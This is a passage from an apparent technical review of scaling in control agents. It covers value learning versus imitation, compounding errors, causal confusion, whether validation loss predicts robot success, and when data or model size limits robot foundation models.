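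For the improvement term, PAC samples ten actions from a slightly older copy of the actor and weights each by exp(Q/η), where η controls how strongly the weights favour high values. The actor then learns to predict these actions much as it would recorded ones, except that actions with higher weights count for more. Setting α to 1 gives behaviour cloning, and PAC uses 0.75.

The imitation term keeps the actor close to actions in the data, where the critic's estimates are more reliable. Springenberg and colleagues found that this was enough to stabilise training. On 32 tasks with simulated bodies, a 73-million-parameter version reached 37% of expert performance with the imitation weight α at 0, 85% with α at 0.8, and 82% with pure cloning. But α = 0 worked best for stacking data made up mostly of failures.

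Six checkpoints from each training run were tested on 102 simulated tasks to find which model size gave the highest return for each compute budget C. Power laws were then fitted for the best number of parameters, N ∝ Cᵃ, and the best number of tokens, D ∝ Cᵇ.

| | PAC | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for parameters, a | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| Exponent for tokens, b | about 0.266 | about 0.266 |
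| Growth in best size for ten times the compute | 8.3-fold | 6.7-fold |
| Best size for one pass through the data | 954 million | 1.33 billion |

Springenberg and colleagues suggest that the exponent for parameters is higher in PAC because the critic needs extra capacity. The difference is modest, and the fits cover five model sizes and a hundredfold range of compute. The 100 points behind each fit come from smoothed curves, so they are not independent measurements. The best size for cloning is larger than any model trained. The exponents can't be compared directly with those for language models because extra parameters in PAC add unusually little compute: the largest version has 31 times as many parameters as the smallest but needs only 13 times the compute per update.

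These exponents describe how to divide a compute budget, not how much performance improves. PAC earned higher returns than cloning for the same compute, and its lead grew as compute increased. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that only imitation benefits from scale.

At about one billion parameters, the final scores were much closer on good data than on bad:

| Simulated tasks | Success rate in the data | Behaviour cloning | PAC |
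|---|---|---|---|
| Moving 15 kinds of body (share of expert score) | not given | 84.6% | 87.7% |
| Inserting gears | 97% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Building towers | 75% | 71.3% | 69.3% |
| Building pyramids | 75% | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| Stacking, from a weak policy | 28% | 11.0% | 55.0% |

The confidence intervals overlap in every row except the last. On a real robot arm trained with similarly poor data, cloning succeeded in 7.1% of trials, compared with 69.8% for a version of PAC with α adjusted for each dataset. After three rounds of adding the robot's own attempts to the data, success reached 93.2%, and neither gain came from more parameters.

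The full-size Gato scored 63.6% on the tasks in the first row. Cloning with PAC's architecture and data beat it by 21 points, while switching from cloning to PAC's objective added only 3 points. For agents of about the same size with good data, other design choices mattered more than the objective.

Dong and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because PAC was one of the earlier methods that performed worse when they enlarged its critic. But their largest model had 26 million parameters, fewer than Springenberg and colleagues' smallest. They also worked on one task at a time and trained the actor differently. Either the broader data or the different training could explain why PAC improved with size in Springenberg and colleagues' study but not in theirs.

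### What newer multi-task agents add

There is now evidence that value learning can also scale in agents that act while they learn. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained value networks of up to one billion parameters this way in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, a project covering 283 simulated tasks. They used residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input, rather than transformers. On a set of humanoid tasks, plain networks got worse with size even when they learned many tasks at once. Networks with normalisation layers improved steadily as they grew, and did best with a cross-entropy loss, as in the Atari work.

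Nauman and colleagues also found that different tasks pushed the shared weights in conflicting directions less often in larger networks. This directly supports the interference explanation, which the Gato experiments did not test, though in a different kind of network from Gato.

Transformers may be more robust to increases in size than simple networks. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) compares the two at 51,000 to 5 million parameters on two simulated walking and hopping tasks, with the same learning settings throughout. The simple networks stopped learning properly as they grew, while the transformers were less affected. This is weak evidence about large generalists because it covers only two tasks and such small networks.

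Agents that learn to predict the consequences of their actions can also improve with size. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes results for one of them, TD-MPC2, on 80 simulated tasks. Its score rose from 16.0 to 70.6 as it grew from 1 million to 317 million parameters. That is about 22 points for each tenfold increase, with no sign of levelling off. But this approach doesn't guarantee large gains: in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a similar agent called Newt gained less from size than MR.Q, which estimates values directly but uses the kind of internal representations found in predictive models.

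A supervised imitation loss does not by itself ensure that a larger model performs better. *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025) reports that Prompt-DT, a Decision Transformer that handles many tasks, stopped improving meaningfully beyond 20 million parameters, and that making it larger did not make up for the performance it lost as the number of tasks grew. Lee and colleagues' agent, trained with a similar objective, improved well past that size.

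The gains from size also seem to level off in a larger imitation experiment, though the cause is unclear. Kulak (2026), in *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, trained a transformer called LDM-v0 to copy specialist agents in about 3,000 environments, including games, driving simulators and stock trading. On an in-distribution test, the share of environments where LDM-v0 reached at least 80% of the specialist's performance rose substantially between 32 million and 308 million parameters but hardly changed at 736 million.

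The largest version did not fit in memory at the usual batch size, so Kulak trained it on batches of 384 sequences instead of 1,024, which could have hurt its performance. The parameter counts may also misrepresent capacity. The 308-million-parameter version has 12 layers of width 768, which contain about 85 million parameters by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, so most of its parameters are probably in the parts that convert inputs and outputs.

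On present evidence, the training objective does not by itself decide whether a control agent benefits from size. Value learning needs more safeguards than imitation, but with them its performance has improved with size up to about one billion parameters, and its advantage over imitation is clearest when the data is poor. It is still unclear whether this continues in much larger transformers. Springenberg and colleagues proposed trying models of several billion parameters next, and repeating their comparison at that scale would be a good test.

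## Does lower prediction error mean better control?

Researchers usually fit scaling laws to prediction error, which they can measure on recordings without running the agent, but users care about whether the agent completes its task, such as stacking a block or driving a car safely to its destination. Among agents that differ only in scale, lower error on held-out demonstrations generally goes with better control. The relationship is unreliable between agents of different designs, and in one recent robot experiment lower error went with worse control.

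Lower prediction error may not mean better control, because control involves feedback. In an open-loop test, the agent predicts actions for recorded situations, so its predictions don't affect what it observes next, whereas in a closed-loop test it carries out its actions and each one does.

### How small errors add up

A driving agent that steers slightly too far left ends up closer to the kerb than the demonstrators did. It has little training data for that position, so its next error is likely to be larger.

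Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage for behaviour cloning. An episode has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of the agent's policy π, and J(π*) is the demonstrator's. The error rate ε is the probability that the agent chooses a different action from the demonstrator in the situations that the demonstrator visits. Then

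J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The agent's extra cost is at most its error rate times the square of the episode's length. Doubling the length quadruples this limit, even if no step gets harder.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for why the limit on spoiled steps grows with the square of the number of steps, T. The agent has T chances to make its first mistake, and if it never recovers, that mistake can spoil up to T steps. For 400 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 160 spoiled steps. If the agent never recovered from its first mistake, the average would be about 70.

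In many real tasks, mistakes are easier to recover from. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, derived a limit of uTε on the extra cost, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately. If the demonstrator could always repair the damage within five steps, u would be at most 5, and the limit in the same example would fall from 160 to 2.

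In this second formula, however, ε is the error rate in the situations that the agent itself reaches, few of which appear in held-out demonstrations. An agent can therefore have a very low validation error and still choose bad actions once it drifts. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the agent acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the agent reached, and the agent is retrained on all the data together.

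### A smooth fall in error over 400 steps

A 20-second attempt by Gato's block-stacking arm takes 400 steps. If each step has the same chance p of an unrecoverable mistake, regardless of what happened before, the agent succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. The success rate is about 2% when p is 1%, 13% when p is 0.5%, and 67% when p is 0.1%.

Now suppose that p halves with every tenfold increase in parameter count, which is a smooth power law:

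| Parameters relative to the smallest agent | Chance of a fatal mistake per step | Success over 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.25% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.125% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.0625% | 78% |

Someone who tested only the two smallest agents would probably conclude that size hardly matters. The success rate would then seem to jump over the next three sizes, although p fell by the same proportion each time. On a 40-step task, the first three agents would succeed in 45%, 67% and 82% of attempts. So whether the success rate seems to jump, and at what size, depends on the length of the task as well as on the agent.

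Lower prediction error doesn't always mean better control, partly because real agents can recover from mistakes. A gripper that misses a block can often try again, so many errors only cause a delay. The likelihood and seriousness of mistakes also vary from step to step. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of putting a peg in a hole, where only the aligning phase needs high precision. If 380 of 400 steps are free movement and the agent halves its error on those alone, its average error falls by nearly half, but the peg goes in no more often.

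A scaling law can also be fitted to the failure rate instead of prediction error. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) does this for three manipulation tasks, including peg insertion, and finds that the failure rate falls as a power law in the amount of training data. The 400-step formula would produce the same pattern at high success rates, because the failure rate is close to 400 × p when p is small. But the experiment varied the amount of data, and the power law may not hold for parameter count.

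### Copying the last action

An agent can also reach low prediction error by learning the wrong rule. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving agent whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light and the braking nearly always occur together, so the agent can achieve low error by learning to brake when the light is on. On the road, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until someone presses the brake.

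Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal this mistake, because they contain the same correlation. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the game *Grand Theft Auto V* with two driving agents that had identical architectures, only one of which received its own past positions. That agent's error measure on held-out recordings was 16% lower, but it drove little more than half as far as the other agent and had nearly twice as many collisions.

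The most common version seems to be copying the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. An agent that always copies predicts every step of that recording correctly except the one where the car starts moving, but on the road it would never start. Over 400 steps, its error rate is 0.25%. In the table above, an agent with a 0.25% chance of a fatal mistake at each step succeeds 37% of the time, whereas this one always fails.

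Wen and colleagues looked for copying of past actions in six simulated control tasks, using agents that received the two latest observations. They measured how well a separate small network could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the cloned agent's actions were more predictable than the expert's, and some simulated cheetahs never started moving. The agent generally earned a smaller share of the expert's reward in tasks where the difference in predictability was larger.

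### Does scale reduce copying?

A larger network could increase copying, because it can fit any regularity in the data more closely, or reduce it, because it can learn more from the images. Yue, Salia and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026) with transformer agents of 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The agents learned to play 3D video games with a keyboard and mouse from about 7,000 hours of human play, or from subsets as small as 6% of it.

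These agents act 20 times a second, and players rarely change keys that fast, so an agent can often predict the next action correctly by copying the last one. Yue and colleagues still gave the network its past actions, because agents with this input held keys down for several frames, as people do.

To measure copying, they replaced some of the images in a recorded sequence with images from another scene in the same game and left the record of past actions unchanged. They computed how much the agent's predictions changed using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Suppose an agent assigns a 90% probability to holding down the forward key. If the probability is still 90% after the swap, the agent was ignoring the images and the divergence is zero. If it drops to 50%, the divergence is 0.37.

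The score rose with model size and the amount of data, except that larger networks did not reliably do better on the smallest dataset (30 million frames). So extra parameters seem to reduce copying only when there is enough data to learn a better rule.

A toy version of the braking problem gave a similar result. The network's inputs were an obstacle signal, a brake light and three sources of random noise, and deeper networks learned to rely on the obstacle faster. A network with no nonlinear layers made no progress, although it could have represented the right answer. Depth is probably not the whole story in the full-sized agents, because the 600-million-parameter version has fewer layers than the 300-million one:

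| Parameters | Layers | Width | Hovercraft lap, seconds (lower is better) | Shooting-game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 10 | 1,024 | 41.1 ± 8.8 | 25.3 ± 6.5 |
| 300 million | 20 | 1,024 | 41.7 ± 8.2 | 25.1 ± 5.6 |
| 600 million | 9 | 2,048 | 38.1 ± 4.2 | 26.5 ± 10.4 |
| 1.2 billion | 22 | 2,048 | 36.8 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 3.7 |

The last two columns give the mean and standard deviation over 16 runs in simple games that were in the training data, so these are in-distribution tests. Increasing the parameter count eightfold made laps about 10% faster and much more consistent. The gain in the shooting game is well within the variation between runs. In commercial games, evaluators who did not know which model they were watching preferred the largest one, but these evaluators were the paper's authors.

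The gains in play are thus much less clear than the trend in the copying measure, perhaps partly because an agent can score well on that measure by reacting to the wrong thing in the images. An agent that braked in response to the dashboard light, for example, would score well. The measure also kept rising during training after the models had begun to overfit, so a higher score doesn't always come with lower error on held-out recordings.

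Yue and colleagues suggest that scaling up both the model and the data may be a practical way to reduce causal confusion. But Guo and colleagues call it "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and prove that in one set-up no amount of data removes it. Their set-up adds a small correction network to a finished robot policy and trains it on moments when a human operator took over. If the policy commands 0.5 and the operator 0.7, the network should learn to output 0.2. But if the network receives the policy's command as an input, it can learn to predict the operator's entire action from the images and then subtract the 0.5. This is much harder than learning a correction, and it discards what the original policy had learned. They solved the problem by removing that input, so in this case the choice of inputs mattered more than scale.

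### Loss and score in games

The best evidence that loss and performance can improve together comes from Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*. They trained agents of many sizes at a range of compute budgets, measured loss on held-out episodes, then had every agent play. For eight Atari games, they used convolutional networks with 1,000 to 5 million parameters. They used transformers only for NetHack, a difficult dungeon game with randomly generated levels, and these had 200,000 to 200 million parameters.

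In every game, agents with lower loss scored higher, and the score rose smoothly. In seven of the eight Atari games, the best agents matched the expert that produced their data.

Tuyls and colleagues then used the NetHack trends to make forecasts. For 40 billion training samples, the loss trend gave a network size of 138 million parameters, and the trained network's loss matched the prediction almost exactly. By the 6ND rule, that run took more than six times the compute of the largest run used to fit the trend. They sized two more agents using the trend in game score, and both did slightly better than predicted.

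For the same 40 billion samples, though, the trend in game score gave a best size of only 32 million parameters, less than a quarter of the size given by the trend in loss. This gap may come from the fitting method. With the method used for the forecasts, the best size grew with compute to the power 0.61 for loss and 0.51 for score, but a second method gave nearly equal exponents, 0.59 and 0.605. A developer who uses loss to choose a model's size could still pick one that is much too large for the best play.

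Tuyls and colleagues expect the trend in NetHack to level off well below the expert's performance. The best agent scored 7,784 with one type of character, well above the previous best of 4,504 for agents trained only on recordings, but the expert's games averaged 17,274. One likely cause is missing information, which more parameters can't replace. The expert is a rule-based program that keeps extensive records of what has happened, and the agent's loss kept falling as the researchers extended its memory to 4,096 steps. Loss also fell when they added the player's inventory, which earlier work had often left out of the inputs.

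All these games award points fairly steadily, so a slightly better player scores slightly higher. Tuyls and colleagues do not assume that the pattern holds where reward is rare. In the 400-step example, where the only reward comes at the end, the score may stay near zero while the loss falls.

### Closed-loop driving

Driving is a harder test because several earlier studies found that open-loop accuracy did not carry over to closed-loop performance. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined the question at Waymo, the driverless-car company, in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained 84 transformers with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of human driving. Each network received five seconds of positions, road layout and traffic lights, and predicted how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

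Loss fell as a power law in training compute and showed signs of approaching a floor. With ten times the compute, the best network had about 4.3 times as many parameters and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. At any given compute budget, the best network was around 50 times smaller than the best language model.

For the closed-loop test, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the networks to follow a route, then had them drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. Ten times a second, the network sampled 128 possible plans. The program chose one close to the average of the others, slightly favoring plans that made more progress, and carried out only its first tenth of a second. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had.

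The number of failures also fell as a power law in training compute, down to a floor. This is strong evidence against the idea that compounding errors must cancel out gains in prediction. The set-up probably helped, because choosing a typical plan out of 128 removes many odd predictions, and replanning every tenth of a second lets the car keep correcting its errors.

The result is only partly about safety. Two of the three ways to fail are departures from the human's progress, so the measure again partly tests imitation, which the networks were trained to do. Baniodeh and colleagues also tuned each network's progress bonus on the final test scenarios, although adjusting one number per network is unlikely to create a whole trend. Because model size and data grew together, the curve does not isolate the effect of parameter count.

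Baniodeh and colleagues think the earlier studies got different results from theirs because those studies compared models that differed in architecture, objective and size all at once. Their own networks shared one simple design.

### When the ranking reverses

A robot experiment from October 2026 fits that explanation. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick up and place an object with a low-cost arm, using between 12 and 200 demonstrations. Cowling then measured the rank correlation between success on the real robot and validation action error, which is the gap between predicted and recorded actions on held-out demonstrations. The correlation is −1 if lower error always goes with higher success and +1 if it always goes with lower success.

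Within each kind of policy, lower prediction error went with more success, and the correlation between the two ranged from −0.23 to −0.88. Across the four kinds, at 200 demonstrations, the correlation was +0.90, so the kinds with higher error tended to succeed more. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

Even within one kind of policy, the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Among copies trained on the same data with different random seeds, it did not predict success at all. The error seems to have reflected how much data each policy was trained on, but not which of two similar policies would work. Cowling did not vary parameter count within a design, so the experiment can't show whether error would correctly rank small and large versions of the same design.

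In some of the failed attempts, the arm never moved. When Cowling excluded those attempts for SmolVLA, a small VLA, the correlation strengthened to −0.81. These failures resemble those of the simulated cheetahs that never moved, although an arm can freeze for other reasons. Cowling recommends reporting them separately from the success rate of attempts in which the arm did move.

The choice of error measure also matters. Three of the four kinds of policy in the experiment build an action by refining random noise, as the ScaleVLA controller does. Their training loss measures how well the network carries out the refinement, not how close the finished action is to the demonstrator's. During training, the loss on held-out demonstrations rose two- to fivefold while the action error fell by up to 29%, so a researcher who looked only at the loss would have concluded that these policies were getting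 worse.

Other offline measures might predict success better, and *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) compares 67 of them with real success in dexterous manipulation. In one group of saved models, the correlation between validation loss and the rate at which the robot inserted an object after picking it up was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

Yue and colleagues' early agents had excellent training metrics but played badly, partly because the training and game-playing software shrank images with different functions. The shrunken images looked identical to a person, but the network's outputs differed, and play improved after the researchers made the resizing match exactly.

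## When is data, and not model size, the limit?

Data is the limit when the training set contains too little for extra parameters to learn. A network can also be too small to learn from more data, and robot developers have met both limits. Researchers at the electronics company Xiaomi, using 20,000 hours of recordings, found that prediction error depended more on the amount of data than on the size of the network. The robotics company Generalist AI found that its smallest network stopped improving on a dataset of 270,000 hours, while larger ones kept improving.

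### How to split a compute budget

A developer with a fixed compute budget can spend it on a bigger network or on more training data. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024), Pearce, Rashid and colleagues measured the best balance for agents that imitate people playing *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four online fighting game. Their recordings cover 8.6 years of play, and the networks predicted the players' button presses and joystick movements ten times a second.

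Like Springenberg and colleagues, they fitted power laws to the best split between parameters and data at each compute budget C. They defined the best split as the one with the lowest loss. The power laws are N ∝ Cᵃ for parameters and D ∝ C¹⁻ᵃ for inputs, and the exponents add up to 1 because training compute is about 6 × N × D. If a is 0.5, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models, the best use of ten times the compute is 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much data. If a is below 0.5, data should grow faster than parameters.

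The best split of extra compute between parameters and data depended on how images entered the network. When each image became 540 tokens, the optimal parameter count grew as compute to the power a = 0.32, so with ten times the compute, the best model had 2.1 times the parameters and trained on 4.8 times the data. When a small convolutional network condensed each image into a single vector, a was 0.66, and the same increase in compute meant 4.6 times the parameters and 2.2 times the data.

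Part of this gap comes from the fitting method. Pearce and colleagues prefer to find the network with the lowest loss at each budget, but that requires training small networks until larger ones overtake them. The 540-token networks with more than 2 million parameters were still improving when training ended, so Pearce and colleagues fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to their unfinished curves. They then calculated a as β/(α + β), where α and β describe how fast the loss falls with size and with data. The same method gives 0.47 for the single-vector agents, which reduces the difference to 0.15, less than half of the original gap.

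Even the exponent of 0.32 is uncertain. Of the four model sizes trained in that format, the best had 2 million parameters at 10¹⁸ operations and 11 million at 10¹⁹. This increase is much larger than the exponent implies, although four sizes are too few to locate the best one precisely.

Other agents mostly have exponents above 0.5:

| Source | Task | Exponent for parameters | Growth in best size for ten times the compute |
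|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Video game, 540 tokens per image | 0.32 | 2.1-fold |
| Pearce and colleagues | Video game, one vector per image | 0.47 or 0.66 | 3.0- or 4.6-fold |
| Tuyls and colleagues | NetHack, sized by loss | 0.59 or 0.61 | 3.9- or 4.1-fold |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Driving | about 0.63 | 4.3-fold |
| Springenberg and colleagues | Simulated bodies and robots, behaviour cloning | 0.83 | 6.7-fold |

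The experiments differ in what they count as an input and cover different ranges of compute, so the table can't be used to rank the tasks.

### Why image tokens change the balance

In the 540-token format, the transformer processes 540 image tokens and 16 action tokens for each moment of play, so a network with one million parameters does about a billion operations for each action it predicts. With one vector per image, the same network does about two million. The extra computation in the 540-token format means that even a small network can represent a complicated rule, and it keeps improving for a long time before its size limits it, so more of the budget should go to data.

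The loss is also sparse, because only the 16 action tokens, 3% of the total, count towards it. And an action is an ambiguous label, because the recorded joystick position is the same whether a player runs straight ahead to chase an enemy, to escape from one or to reach a checkpoint.

To test whether sparse and vague labels could shift the exponent, Pearce and colleagues trained tiny language models on Shakespeare. Some models predicted every character in a 16-character passage, while others predicted only which of two randomly assigned groups the last character belonged to. The exponent fell from 0.63 in the first set of models to 0.15 in the second.

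They also trained networks of the same design to predict the next image instead of the next action, so that 97% of the tokens counted towards the loss. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the best image predictor had 110 million parameters and the best action predictor had 11 million. By the 6ND rule, the image predictor would process about 760 hours of play within that budget, and the action predictor about 7,600.

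Gato's format resembles the 540-token one, since its block-stacking task has 128 image tokens for every five action tokens. Springenberg and colleagues' PAC architecture condenses thousands of tokens into 32 vectors and has a much higher exponent. This fits the explanation, although the two projects differ in many other ways.

The action predictors in these experiments had at most about 50 million parameters, and Pearce and colleagues measured only their loss. An 894-million-parameter network matched their extrapolated predictions well, but it predicted images. Applying the exponents to robot policies with billions of parameters is therefore a large extrapolation.

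### When the recordings run out

All these exponents also assume that more data is available whenever a larger budget requires it. This is reasonable for the agents Zheng and colleagues trained, which produce new frames by playing, so more data requires only more compute. A robot developer has to pay for operators, robot time and resetting the scene after each attempt, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that training compute includes none of these costs. Robot recordings are also highly repetitive. At ten frames a second, a gripper that takes three seconds to reach a cup yields 30 nearly identical examples, so a large dataset can behave like a smaller one repeated many times.

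When the amount of data is fixed, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is more useful than the exponents. It calculates the loss by adding a size penalty, A/N^α, and a data penalty, B/D^β, to a floor, E. Suppose the size penalty is 0.1, the data penalty is 0.4, and α and β are both 0.3. Ten times the parameters would lower the loss by 0.05, and even an infinitely large network could lower it by only 0.1. Ten times the data would lower it by 0.2. In this case, data is the main limit, although a larger network still helps a little.

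The formula has some support in robotics, at least on the data side. *Mind to Hand* (2025) kept a robot policy's model size constant, fitted the effect of limited data, and closely predicted the validation loss observed later. It kept size constant because robot developers often inherit it from a pretrained model.

The formula leaves out overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples and gets worse on new ones. Pearce and colleagues suggest that overfitting explains why some researchers, who worked with small, fixed datasets, found only a weak link between validation loss and performance. The game-playing agents of Tuyls and colleagues had plenty of data, and Pearce and colleagues found correlations between their loss and score stronger than −0.94 in every game they checked.

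### Data and size in Xiaomi-Robotics-1

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA that Xiaomi released in July 2026 and compares how data and model size affect prediction error and performance on real robots. The model has versions with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters. In each, more than 80% of the parameters are in a pretrained Qwen3-VL backbone, and the rest are in a smaller network that produces action chunks.

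In pretraining, the model learns to predict the movements of handheld grippers from camera images and a description of how the scene changes, using data from people who did everyday tasks with the grippers. In post-training, it learns mainly from robot recordings with ordinary instructions. The final model used more than 100,000 hours of pretraining data, but Guo, Jin and colleagues ran their scaling experiments on about 20,000 hours to save compute.

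Guo, Jin and colleagues first trained the 5.1-billion-parameter version on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the 20,000 hours. Validation action error fell with each increase. On the two smallest datasets, the error fell and then rose during training, a sign of overfitting, so they stopped those runs early. They then trained all three sizes on the full 20,000 hours. Larger versions had lower error, but the error differed less between sizes than between amounts of data. They concluded that models with billions of parameters may already have enough capacity for this dataset, which would make the amount of data the main bottleneck.

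The overfitting supports this reading because it shows that a 5.1-billion-parameter model needed more than 5,000 hours of data to keep learning. The comparison between the gaps is weaker evidence because the amount of data varied eightfold and the model size only fourfold.

The real-robot results are harder to reconcile with the idea that data is the limit. After post-training, the robots stored shoes, packed bags, organised tables and tidied sofas. All four tasks were in the post-training data, but the rooms and the particular objects were new.

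| Pretraining data | Parameters | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 billion | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 5.1 billion | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 5.1 billion | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 2.6 billion | 61% |
| 20,000 hours | 5.1 billion | 75% |
| 20,000 hours | 10.5 billion | 79% |

Halving the data lowers the score of the 5.1-billion-parameter version trained on 20,000 hours by 6 points, and halving the model size lowers it by 14. Over the full ranges, eight times the data added 22 points, or about 7 per doubling, while four times the parameters added 18 points, or about 9 per doubling. The rise from 26% to 75% overstates the effect of adding more data, because more than half of it comes from the first 2,500 hours. It mostly shows that some pretraining on actions is much better than none.

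These differences may be partly noise. Guo, Jin and colleagues don't state how many trials each percentage is based on. They ran ten per task in a separate fine-tuning test, but ten trials can't give a score like 58%. The three sizes scored 58%, 75% and 92% on the shoe task, which would fit 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 trials. On the sofa task, the two larger versions scored 80% and 77%, which would fit 24 and 23 successes in 30. The number of trials could also be larger.

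If each task had between 12 and 30 trials, the difference between two overall success rates would have a standard error of roughly 6 to 9 points. In that case, the 18-point gap between the smallest and largest versions is probably real, but the 4-point and 6-point gaps could easily be due to chance, as could the apparent advantage of size over data.

The prediction errors support a data bottleneck, but the success rates support it much less, if at all. This may be because a larger backbone retains more information about objects and rooms from its earlier training on images and text. That information may add little when the model predicts gripper movements in recordings similar to its training data, but help a lot when a robot has to find shoes in an unfamiliar room. If so, part of the gain attributed to size comes from the backbone's earlier training.

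Xiaomi (2026) says on its project page that success rates show no sign of saturating as either data or model size grows. For model size, this is optimistic, because the ratio of successes to failures nearly doubled between the first two versions, from 1.6 to 3.0, but then rose only to 3.8. With so few trials, though, it would be just as premature to say that the gains are levelling off.

*A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) concludes that capacity and data interact, and advises researchers to state what they hold fixed. Guo, Jin and colleagues varied the amount of data at only one model size, and the model size at only one amount of data, so their experiment can't show whether the largest model would gain more from extra data than the smallest.

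### A small model that stopped learning

Model size was instead the limit in Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025). The company had collected 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. It compared models with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters. The smallest stopped improving early in pretraining, while the 6-billion-parameter model did better and the 7-billion-parameter model did best.

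Generalist AI compares this to "ossification", a term from research on language models for small networks that stop absorbing new data. Its evidence about scaling comes from several curves, which measure different things:

| What varied | What the company measured |
|---|---|
| Model size and pretraining compute | Next-action error on a task absent from training, without fine-tuning |
| Amount of pretraining data | Validation loss and next-action error after fine-tuning on 16 sets of tasks |
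| Amount of pretraining data | Success of real robots after fine-tuning, in blind comparisons |
| Number of pretraining trajectories | Next-action error after fine-tuning, fitted with a power law |

Generalist AI varied model size only in the first comparison, where it measured prediction error on recordings. Lower error probably goes with better control here, because the models belong to one family. But the company published no robot success rates by model size, so the 1-billion-parameter model's failure to improve has been shown only for prediction.

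The company also calls the difference between the models a "phase transition". The experiment included no model between 1 and 6 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the change is sudden or gradual. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula produces a plateau without any threshold. As the data grows, the data penalty shrinks towards zero and the loss levels off at E + A/N^α, which is higher for a smaller network. The curves also show compute only relative to the largest model, so it's impossible to tell from them how many hours of recordings the smallest model had processed when it stalled.

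Generalist AI notes that ossification in language models occurred at around 10 million parameters, and suggests that physical skill may need far more computation than abstract reasoning. Driving is a partial counterexample, since Baniodeh and colleagues found steady gains with networks of at most 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of driving, more than GEN-0's entire dataset. But their networks received the positions of other road users and a map of the road, whereas a manipulation model has to interpret camera images, which may account for much of the capacity that GEN-0 needed.

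Generalist AI's later models improved a lot but add little evidence about the effect of size. GEN-1, released in April 2026, was trained on more than 500,000 hours of data. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), it averaged 99% success after fine-tuning, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. Pretraining explains the rise from 19% to 64%, but the rise from 64% to 99% has no single explanation because the company increased data and compute, changed its training methods, added reinforcement learning and changed how the model runs on the robot.

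Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports that next-action error on held-out recordings was still falling after more than eight months of continuous pretraining. The company says it can't yet see where the improvement will level off. This suggests that a large enough model can keep learning from robot data for a long time. However, the company changed the architecture and the algorithms during the run, and it gives neither a parameter count nor a comparison with a smaller model.

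### Why the two companies met different limits

The results are compatible because the companies tested different combinations of model size and data. Xiaomi's smallest model has 2.6 times as many parameters as the Generalist AI model that stalled, and Generalist AI's full dataset was more than 13 times as large as the one in Xiaomi's scaling experiments.

The difference in data alone could explain the two findings, since one formula can produce both. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, the size penalty was 0.1 and the data penalty 0.4. A network with a tenth of the parameters would have a size penalty of 0.2, so data would still be its main limit. With 13.5 times the data, the data penalty would fall to 0.18. Size would then be the main limit for the smaller network, while the larger one would still be limited mainly by data.

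The companies also initialised their models differently. Generalist AI trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch and calls vision-language pretraining a "crutch" for when robot data is scarce. It gives this figure only for GEN-1, but says it had pursued the approach for two years, so GEN-0 was probably similar. Xiaomi's backbone could recognise shoes and sofas before it processed any robot data. A model trained from scratch has to learn both to recognise objects and to handle them from the same recordings, which takes more data and probably uses up a small network's capacity sooner.

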